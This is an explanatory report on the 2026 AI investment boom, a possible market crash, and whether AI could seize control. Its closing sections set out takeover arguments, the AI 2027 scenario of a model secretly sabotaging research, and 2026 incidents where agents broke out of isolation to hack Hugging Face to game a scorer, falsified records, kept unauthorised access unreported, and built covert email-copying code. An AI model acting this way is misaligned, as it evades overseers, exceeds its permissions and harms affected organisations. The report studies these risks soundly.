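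### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money moves in a circle. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal can still make sense, since the developer gets chips and the chipmaker gets shares that may become valuable. But the sales are weak evidence of demand, and if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

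Anthropic has many such ties. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it also raised $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. All seven make chips or run cloud services. Broadcom also guarantees some of Anthropic's leases of chips and equipment, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this relationship creates conflicts of interest that are hard to anticipate. Amazon and Google invest in the company, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

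Even so, money from suppliers cannot explain most of Anthropic's growth. Its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion, more than the whole private investment, and no customer contributed more than a tenth of that revenue. By September, nearly 12,000 organisations were each spending at least $100,000 a year. Circular financing is a more serious concern for companies that mainly sell computing power to AI developers, because their customers often pay with investors' money.

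### The sell-off of late 2026

AI shares fell and recovered several times in 2026. By the end of March, the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, had fallen at least 10 percent from its recent high, but by May it was back at record highs. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) attributes later drops to Broadcom's cautious sales target in June, a cheap new Chinese model in July, and a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development in September. Borrowing costs also rose, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates for the first time since 2023 and yields on long-term government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002.

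The larger fall began after Nvidia and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, reached records on 6 October. By the end of the month, investors around the world were selling AI shares because they worried that spending on data centres would not pay off quickly enough. On 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Many investors expected a political backlash against data centres, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, according to Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026). About a week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down amid a scandal over his private life.

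Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, during this turmoil. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, more than any company before it. SpaceX had raised about $75 billion in June, or $86 billion including extra shares sold later. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

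That price depends on much more growth. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors were willing to pay 20 times its yearly profit, it would need revenue of $350 billion a year to be worth $1.75 trillion. That is about five times its pace in the third quarter, and reaching it would only preserve the value of the shares, with no return for the years of waiting. After 13-fold growth in a year, another fivefold increase is conceivable, but a moderate disappointment would be enough to make the price look far too high.

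The next two weeks were volatile. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below $83, then recovered to $110.76 by 1 December. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and share prices jumped. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's hundred largest non-financial companies, gained more than 6 percent on 23 November. Two days later, new figures put US inflation at 3.8 percent, and the index fell to about 20 percent (the usual threshold for a bear market) below its October record of 31,361 before recovering most of the day's loss (The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026)). It ended November at 27,065, down more than 4 percent for the month and 13.7 percent below the record (EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026)).

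The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 3.8 percent in November, despite rising 8.23 percent over the month's last six trading sessions (The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026)). It fell another 2.37 percent on 4 December. Investors had just learned of OpenAI's weak sales, and Nvidia was reportedly about to miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts, two weeks after reports that US regulators were examining its accounting. Nvidia lost almost 8 percent that day. CoreWeave and Oracle, which both have OpenAI as a customer, fell by more, while Anthropic gained 4 percent.

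It is difficult to say how much of the fall came from doubts about AI, because there were so many other causes. Higher interest rates reduce the value of all shares, especially those of companies whose profits lie far in the future. In the formula above, raising the required return from 9 to 10 percent cuts the value of a share by 12.5 percent if its payout grows at 2 percent a year, and by 25 percent if it grows at 6 percent. Nvidia had also suffered a leadership crisis and new export controls. On 1 December its shares were still about 34 percent below their record, while the S&P 500 was only 5.3 percent below its own, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). A gap that wide suggests doubts about AI and Nvidia mattered more than the general rise in interest rates.

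Bond prices give more precise evidence because lenders care more about whether the borrower will pay than about growth. A bond's spread is the extra yield it offers over a safe benchmark. Reuters found that the median spread widened over the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Rise in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
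| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

Lenders seem to worry as much about who will pay the rent as about the buildings. The spread rose by 0.61 percentage points on bonds for a data centre leased to Amazon, and by 2.90 points on bonds for one leased to CoreWeave. Lenders also worry about delays. S&P Global Ratings downgraded bonds for a Chicago data centre after problems with power lines pushed its opening into 2028.

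CoreWeave's yield of 17.5 percent implies a serious risk of default. If safe bonds yield 5 percent and lenders expect to recover 40 percent of their money after a default, the extra yield would compensate them for about a one in five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, since investors also demand some extra yield for taking on risk. Lenders' views of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have hardly changed.

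### The case against a bubble

*Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that on 1 December the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times the profits analysts expected its companies to earn, its lowest ratio since 2023. In a typical bubble, this ratio climbs because share prices rise much faster than profits, but here expected profits had grown faster than prices. The investment firm BlackRock saw the fall as an opportunity and recommended that clients hold more US shares in 2027.

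Some of those profits come from the boom itself, which weakens this argument. When a cloud company buys a chip, the chipmaker counts the whole price as revenue at once, while the cloud company spreads the cost over several years. A cut in AI spending would therefore reduce total profits quickly. If profits came in 20 percent below expectations, the ratio would be 21 instead of 17, which is still not extreme, but the shares would no longer look cheap.

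The evidence on capacity is better for the optimists. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, argued in March that this boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using what companies build. In the late 1990s, telecoms firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed for years. In October 2026, by contrast, AI developers wanted more computing power than suppliers could provide, and its price was rising, so companies had not yet built too much.

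Companies could still be planning to build too many data centres. Those under construction now will open in 2027 and 2028, and demand for them depends on customers who may be slow to adopt AI and on developers who still need investors' money. OpenAI recently cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. A drop in the price of computing power, or new data centres standing empty, would be much stronger evidence of overbuilding than a fall in share prices.

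### Has a smaller bubble already burst?

James Mackintosh, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, thinks that if a bubble has burst, it was a small one, limited to data centres and the chips inside them. The economist Jared Bernstein discussed this argument in a November 2026 post. The share price of Micron, which makes memory chips, almost quadrupled in three months and then fell by more than half. Semiconductor shares as a group doubled and then fell 43 percent. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled after it listed in 2025, then lost the entire gain. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which do not depend on AI for most of their income, largely held their value.

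Most of these figures apply to people who bought late. A share that doubles and then falls 43 percent is still 14 percent above its starting price, and the main index of US chip shares was up 32 percent for the year even after the losses of 4 December (The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026)). Chipmakers' shares have so far lost only part of their unusually large gains. The word "burst" suits the neoclouds better, because both their lenders and their shareholders have lost confidence.

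Bernstein is less reassured. He suspects that the neoclouds fell first because they had the most debt, and thinks there is a good chance the losses will spread. He also warns against reading much into the first weeks of any fall. In 1987, shares had dropped much further at the same stage, but they recovered fairly quickly. When the dot-com bubble burst, the market was almost back at its peak 125 trading days later, but it then fell for more than two years. A rebound that began in late November 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of a lasting recovery.

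As of early December, the evidence fits the smaller bubble better than the larger one. Lenders are demanding far more from CoreWeave and Oracle but almost nothing extra from the other big cloud companies, and the computing power already in place has customers. OpenAI could change that because it owes the most relative to its revenue, its sales have stopped growing for now, and several of the weakest borrowers rely on its payments directly or indirectly. If it had to cancel part of its $750 billion in commitments, competitors such as Anthropic might take over the data centres at a lower rent. The capacity would then stay in use, but many of the lenders who financed it would not be fully repaid.

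## What would an AI market crash do to the economy and to AI development?

An unpaid data-centre loan at first hurts only the lender. The damage spreads if the lender then cuts back on other loans, while households that lost money on AI shares spend less and technology companies cancel construction. If all of this happened at once, a crash would harm the economy far more than a fall in share prices alone.

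Large falls in share prices are fairly common, and most pass without a recession. Jared Bernstein counts 45 drops of 10 percent or more in the US market since 1929, including the one that began in October 2026. Of the 44 earlier ones, 15 coincided with a recession.

### From share prices to jobs and loans

People who own shares spend less when prices fall, typically by about 2 to 5 cents a year for each dollar they lose. Suppose US households own $50 trillion of shares, directly and through pension funds, and prices drop 20 percent. At 3 cents per dollar, the $10 trillion loss would reduce spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP. A 45 percent drop would reduce spending by about 2 percent of GDP. Even people who never chose to bet on AI would lose money, because AI companies now make up around half of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's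 *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026).

Cancelled investment would hit the economy faster. AI investment is about 3.6 percent of US GDP, so halving it would remove demand worth 1.8 percent of GDP. Part of that loss would fall on other countries, because the US imports many of its chips. According to a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the investor and author Ruchir Sharma, which Minval published in Russian, chip exports have lifted Taiwan's growth close to double digits in some recent quarters, and net exports, mostly of AI-related goods, supply a third of China's growth. US growth would slow even if AI investment only stopped rising as a share of GDP. A rise from 2.6 to 3.6 percent of GDP in one year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, but if investment then stays at 3.6 percent, it adds almost nothing beyond keeping pace with the economy.

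Losses at lenders are the most dangerous of the three because lenders use borrowed money themselves. A shareholder who has not borrowed and loses $5 million is only $5 million poorer. But a lender that has made $100 million of loans with $90 million of borrowed money and $10 million of its own loses half its own money if $5 million of the loans go bad. To get back to one dollar of its own for every ten dollars of loans, it must raise new capital or shrink its loans from $95 million to $50 million. The $5 million loss could therefore take $45 million of credit away from other borrowers, many of whom have nothing to do with AI.

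The Bank of England's July report models such a crash. In its scenario, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. US shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. Higher corporate borrowing costs account for about half of that loss (1.1 points), and falling share prices account for 36 percent (0.8 points).

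The Bank of England did not expect this to break the British financial system, since banks had already passed stress tests that covered losses on this scale. But in the model, the markets for US and British government bonds keep working well, and the Bank acknowledges that the consequences could be more serious if they did not. The American economy would probably lose more than the British one, because US households own more of the shares and US firms do much of the building.

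### The official warnings of late 2026

By the autumn, the main official bodies were worried about several shocks hitting at once. On 13 October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed an AI-driven fall in markets, a jump in government bond yields and a major cyberattack as possible shocks. AI investment had been offsetting the economic drag from the war in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). An AI crash would remove that support while energy was still expensive.

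The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets. Most had enough capital, but banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets came out "weak", up from 18 percent in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The test combined both shocks, so it does not show how much harm an AI slowdown would do by itself.

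The European Central Bank (ECB) focused on debt in its review of 18 November. It estimated that the big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, well above the debts on their balance sheets, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The ECB compared the companies' rapid move to borrowing with the dot-com boom and the American mortgage boom of the 2000s, but it did not call AI a bubble.

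The ECB's figures for banks are less alarming than that comparison suggests. Euro area banks had promised €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, and the borrowers had not yet drawn €11 billion of it (UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*). That is a very small sum for a banking system with tens of trillions of euros in assets. The ECB saw more weakness in parts of the non-bank sector, where safeguards are "less developed", according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). If an investment fund's clients all want their money back, the fund may have to sell bonds into a falling market, which pushes prices down for other holders.

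The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) came out on 26 November, after much of the autumn sell-off. It found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British system had held up. But it described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and judged that trouble in one area was growing more likely to spread to another. It still considered share prices "stretched" after the falls, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* by Milliken and Seers. The autumn was a mild test. The Nasdaq-100 fell by about a fifth at its worst, less than half the drop in the July model, and borrowing costs barely rose for the strongest borrowers.

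Governments and central banks would also find it harder than usual to respond. In 2001, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent within a year. With US inflation at 3.8 percent, cuts on that scale would risk pushing prices up further. The IMF's October report says that high debt and inflation leave governments and central banks generally with less room to act than they had for much of the past two decades (Santander's *International Monetary Fund*).

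### The railway mania and the dot-com bust

Two earlier booms give some idea of how long the damage could last.

| | British railway mania | Dot-com and telecoms bust |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds, 1845 to 1850 | 78 percent (Nasdaq Composite), March 2000 to October 2002 |
| Damage to the economy | Financial crisis in 1847, low point in 1848 | Recession from March to November 2001, with unemployment rising until mid-2003 |
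| Benefit to everyone else | Track more than doubled between 1845 and 1850 | Cheap bandwidth within a few years, online video from 2005 |

In the 1840s, a British investor could buy a railway share by paying a deposit, often a tenth of its price, and the rest in stages as the company built the line. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new railway in 1846 alone, and when share prices fell, investors still owed most of the money. Their payments drained cash from other businesses in 1847, when railway building was taking close to 7 percent of national income and a poor harvest had forced Britain to spend heavily on imported grain. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved, but by 1850 Britain had around 6,000 miles of track. Passengers and manufacturers benefited as soon as each line opened, although many shareholders earned poor returns for years.

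The dot-com crash was deeper for investors but milder for the economy. The Nasdaq Composite did not regain its March 2000 level until 2015, yet the recession lasted only eight months. One reason is that most of the early losses fell on shareholders of internet companies that had little debt. Telecoms firms did more damage to lenders because they had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Most of the new fibre was still unused. Buyers bought it for a fraction of what it had cost to lay, and the cheap bandwidth helped make services like YouTube possible.

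Sharma expects AI to go the same way. He cites a 2018 study which found that the most revolutionary technologies of the past two centuries all came with a major stock market bubble. He thinks the AI boom will end in a crash that drives out the weakest companies and strengthens the survivors, and that the damage will be "severe but not permanent" (quoted in The Week, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, 2026). The history supports the claim that a crash need not stop a useful technology. It is weaker evidence on whether AI is that useful, because the study covered technologies that had already proved their worth.

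The comparison is weakest on what a crash would leave behind. Unused fibre from 2001 still worked perfectly in 2006. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, new chips would do 7.6 times as much work for the same money after five years. A chip that sat in a warehouse for five years would therefore be worth at most 13 percent of its original price, and its heavy use of electricity might reduce its value further.

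Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings, power lines and cooling systems, which last longer than chips. But the Bank of England warned in its July report that even a data centre can become outdated if it cannot support the latest chips. The report also cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips could need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years, so the problem of assets becoming outdated is likely to grow. However, demand for older chips is strong, which suggests that they may stay useful for longer than pessimists assume.

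After a crash, cheap AI chips would benefit everyone else quickly or hardly at all. The chips are already in use, unlike most of the fibre in 2001, and they would be scrap if nobody wanted them for five years.

### How much would AI progress slow down?

A crash would hurt some AI developers much more than others. Most hyperscalers spent more on AI infrastructure this year than their businesses brought in, according to the ECB, so they would have to cut back if they lost access to lenders. But they could still spend what their businesses earn, which is an enormous amount. Alphabet could keep funding Google DeepMind's research from advertising profits. OpenAI would be in a much weaker position because it relies on new investment to meet its commitments. A developer that could not pay for its computing power might have to sell itself to a cloud company. Fewer companies could therefore end up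 controlling AI development, even if the total amount of research hardly fell.

The yearly growth factors for effective compute from Genewein and colleagues (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, or about 11 in total) also allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. If each equal step in capability takes the same multiple of effective compute, a two-year slump would have these effects:

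| During the slump | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace of progress, compared with the boom | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | 62% | 9 months |
| Spending stays flat, and algorithms improve twofold a year | 3-fold | 45% | 13 months |
| Spending halves each year, and algorithms improve twofold a year | 1.5-fold | 17% | 20 months |

The second row allows for slower progress on algorithms, which a shortage of money would probably cause because researchers need computing power to test new ones. The last row is close to a worst case, since chips that companies have already bought would keep working. Bankrupt neoclouds would also have to sell their chips or rent them out cheaply. If that halved the price of computing power, developers would recover about three months of the delay.

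On these assumptions, a crash would delay progress by roughly one to two years. The delay could be longer if investors stayed away for more than two years, or if the boom ended because the technology had stopped improving. In that second case, the stall would have caused the crash, and cheap chips would do little to restart progress.

A crash could speed up or slow down firms' adoption of AI. The Week cites Greg Rosalsky of NPR's *Planet Money*, who says a downturn might push companies to replace workers with AI sooner to save money, or leave them with too little cash to invest in it. Cheaper computing makes faster replacement more likely for simple uses such as customer service, but reorganising a whole company around AI takes money and attention that managers rarely have in a recession.

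### A crash caused by AI's success

AI could also damage the economy by working too well. Citrini Research, which publishes investment analysis, described this possibility in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026, calling it a scenario and not a prediction. It is written as a report from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak.

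In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers. Companies lay people off and spend part of the savings on more AI, which can then replace more people. The workers who lose their jobs are mostly well paid, and the best-paid tenth of Americans account for about half of consumer spending, so sales fall across the economy. Companies respond by cutting costs again, replacing more workers with AI. Output looks healthy in the national statistics, but the money goes to the owners of computing power, who spend little of it in shops and restaurants.

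The losses then reach lenders. Software companies default because their customers can build their own tools with AI, and investors begin to doubt mortgages that looked safe when banks made them. A highly paid programmer with excellent credit was a very good borrower in 2025, but may not be one if AI can do the programmer's job.

The scenario led investors to sell shares. On 23 February, the first trading day after its publication, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 percent, and companies that the scenario named as losers, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell much more. New US tariffs also unsettled the market that day, so the scenario cannot explain the whole drop. Similar fears had already hurt share prices. The Bank of England's July report notes that new AI models led investors to doubt the future of software businesses in the first quarter of 2026.

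Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply arguing that such a collapse would require several unlikely things at once. Firms would have to adopt AI far faster than they adopted earlier technologies, AI would have to replace nearly all the labour in the affected jobs, and the government would have to do nothing about it. Citadel added that computing prices would limit the replacement of workers, because a rush to replace them would increase demand for computing power and raise its price until people became the cheaper option again.

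Total demand also depends on whether the owners of capital spend or invest their gains, as it does in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. In the Citrini story they do little of either, but building data centres is itself a large form of spending.

These are good reasons to doubt that total demand will collapse by 2028, but weaker reasons to doubt the part of the story about credit, because the people who gain from AI are not the ones who owe the mortgages. Suppose AI takes $100 billion of yearly wages from indebted office workers and adds $100 billion to the profits of cloud companies. Total income stays the same, but many of the workers can no longer pay their lenders. Modest mortgage losses could therefore begin well before unemployment reached 10 percent.

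The two kinds of crash would look different from the start. If investors had overestimated AI, its developers' revenue would fall short of expectations and the price of computing power would drop. In a crash of the Citrini kind, revenue and the price of computing power would both be rising, and the first signs of trouble would be missed payments by office workers with good credit records. The late-2026 sell-off was closer to the first kind, since it followed doubts about OpenAI's sales and the return on data centres.

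## Could AI systems seize control, and how quickly?

A market crash might delay advanced AI by a year or two, but people would still have to control it when it arrived. There has never been an AI takeover, so the case for worrying about one rests mostly on argument. Real incidents since the summer of 2026 have added some evidence, which supports some steps of the argument much better than others.

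### The argument and the main objections

1. Developers build AI systems that are much better than people at planning and research.
2. Some of these systems have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Many goals give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Safeguards fail to catch or stop such a system.
5. The system can win against the people who oppose it.

A system has a "goal" here if its actions reliably work towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each of them is likely. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of a takeover would be 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 3 percent.

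People who doubt the first premise say that progress may stall or, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that few real tasks reward superhuman intelligence. But a temporary stall would only postpone the problem, and large numbers of fast AI workers could partly make up for lacking superhuman intelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with 300,000 copies of a model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 15 million researchers, although they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

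The second premise follows from how developers train AI. They cannot write goals directly into a model, so they reward behaviour that scores well. If the scorer can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, training rewards both equally. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that humans got their drive to dominate from natural selection, which AI has not gone through. This is a good objection to the claim that all intelligent things crave power, but the argument here doesn't depend on that claim.

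A better objection is that language models learn from human writing, understand human values fairly well, and mostly do what users ask. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a model could start out helpful and honest, but they expect long training on difficult tasks to erode these traits, because bending the rules sometimes earns a higher score. They also acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what goals would result.

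Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and impossible to achieve after a shutdown. The third premise is based on this idea, which is known as instrumental convergence. It applies most strongly to ambitious, long-term goals. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight by five o'clock would gain nothing from controlling a data centre and would take a risk by trying. Most of today's agents do roughly this kind of job. But customers would pay far more for AI that could run a business for years, so developers have a strong incentive to train systems that pursue long-term goals.

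Developers use other AI models as monitors, can read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, and can switch a model off. The first takeover attempts would also probably come from systems too weak to succeed, which would give developers a chance to learn. This is one of the better reasons for optimism, but safeguards have to work every time. If they stopped 99 percent of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts got through would be 63 percent. A very capable system would also have a reason to behave well until it expected to win, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe.

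### Would superior intelligence be enough to win?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Natural selection shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that are just as far from what developers wanted. They argue that people would die, even if the AI did not hate them, because it used the land and energy they needed or because they might build a rival to it.

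They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but those methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the AI would win. They compare the contest to a chess game against the best computer program, where you can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because both chess players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and three pawns would lose to a competent amateur with a full set. An AI would start without an army or factories, in buildings where people can cut off the power.

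Critics add that the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, and that learning about the world often requires slow experiments that reasoning can't replace. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become unusually persuasive.

A takeover might not need extraordinary persuasion. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains influence through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and officials already want to use it because they fear falling behind China. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

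The fifth premise therefore depends on how much power people give AI before anything goes wrong. The critics have the better argument when a system is confined to a few closely watched data centres, but their argument is weaker when it already runs factories, laboratories and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is also hard to justify, since it requires great confidence about the goals of systems that nobody has built.

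### *AI 2027*: a fast takeover, step by step

*AI 2027* is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. The last column of the table compares OpenBrain's progress on algorithms with what people would achieve without AI.

| Date in the story | What happens | Pace of progress on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants help with coding | 1.5 times |
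| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs | 3 times |
| March 2027 | AI is better than the best human coders | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| August 2027 | AI is better than the best human AI researchers | 25 times |
| September 2027 | A new model, Agent-4, secretly works against the company | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 times |

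In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals a model from OpenBrain, a fictional US AI company, in February and is only two months behind by the autumn. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that another of the company's models, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that could expose its real goals. In October, a whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

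In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice. In 2028, American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government to build robot factories and new weapons. The two sides make peace in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a shared one, but the deal is really between the AIs. In mid-2030, the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

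In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and returns to less capable models that reason in readable English. With their help, it eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of executives and officials. The group uses its power fairly well. The American AI gains the cooperation of a hostile Chinese AI by offering it resources in deep space.

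MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the first ending the only realistic one and criticizes the second for its "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought the first was more plausible. They wrote the second by starting from the same point and asking what would most likely keep humans in control.

The story moves quickly partly because it assumes that recent trends will accelerate. By March 2027, its AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take skilled people years. If the length of tasks AI could do at that success rate instead doubled steadily every four months, it would grow from four hours in early 2026, Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, to a working year in early 2029.

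Most of the progress then comes from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. For each step from one level of AI to the next, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how long human researchers would need and adjust for the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people ten years takes less than five months if research goes 25 times faster, but two years if it goes only five times faster. About half of AI progress normally comes from computing power, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress makes AI advance only about five times faster overall.

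Two other assumptions make it harder for people to intervene. OpenBrain's models come to reason in streams of numbers that humans cannot read, instead of in words. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would be considerably more optimistic if the models kept thinking in English. China is also so close behind that OpenBrain's leaders expect to lose the lead if they pause even briefly.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. The start date matters less than the speed. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman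 AIs Compete for Control?*, much the same events could occur if the story began in 2030 or 2035.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The most serious incident so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep each agent isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

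Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve because the designers had made a mistake. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place. OpenAI called their actions an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the exercises, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July.

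A common explanation for such incidents is that agents focus on finishing a task and don't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. A security executive offers it in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. This explanation doesn't fully fit the July break-in, because METR found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

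They also cooperated more than a wish to pass their own tests would explain. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, though the ones it found were all small.

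METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to use AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

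The underlying cause is also unknown. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests that earlier training had rewarded cheating that the scoring program failed to notice (reported in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*). If he is right, this would be a real example of training producing behaviour that developers did not want. Outside researchers would need to rerun the models and search their training data to test such explanations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

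The July break-in was one of many incidents. By October, OpenAI had publicly listed 19, most from May or June, and Financiarul describes several. One agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after considering in its written reasoning whether it had permission. Another, meant to look for public information, got into an organisation's internal system, kept its access after its changes were reversed, and did not report what it had done. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

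On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose working memory had been reset wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. This incident is harder to explain as excessive zeal. OpenAI suspects it was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but Hindustan Times reports that the company is uncertain.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, give a rough idea of how often such behaviour occurs under permissive conditions. In July, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. The testers allowed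 internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so the 8 percent figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

Nobody knows how many rogue agent incidents have gone unnoticed. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

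Together, these cases are strong evidence for the fourth premise, at least for the safeguards that companies used in 2026. They also count against Pinker's claim that a culture of engineering safety would prevent serious accidents. They somewhat support the second premise, since the agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

They are much weaker evidence of lasting goals. Passing a test is a short-term aim, and activity on the agents' main message board fell sharply once many of their runs ended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the agents later took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well. METR's investigation did not cover that episode, so its conclusion about motives may not apply there.

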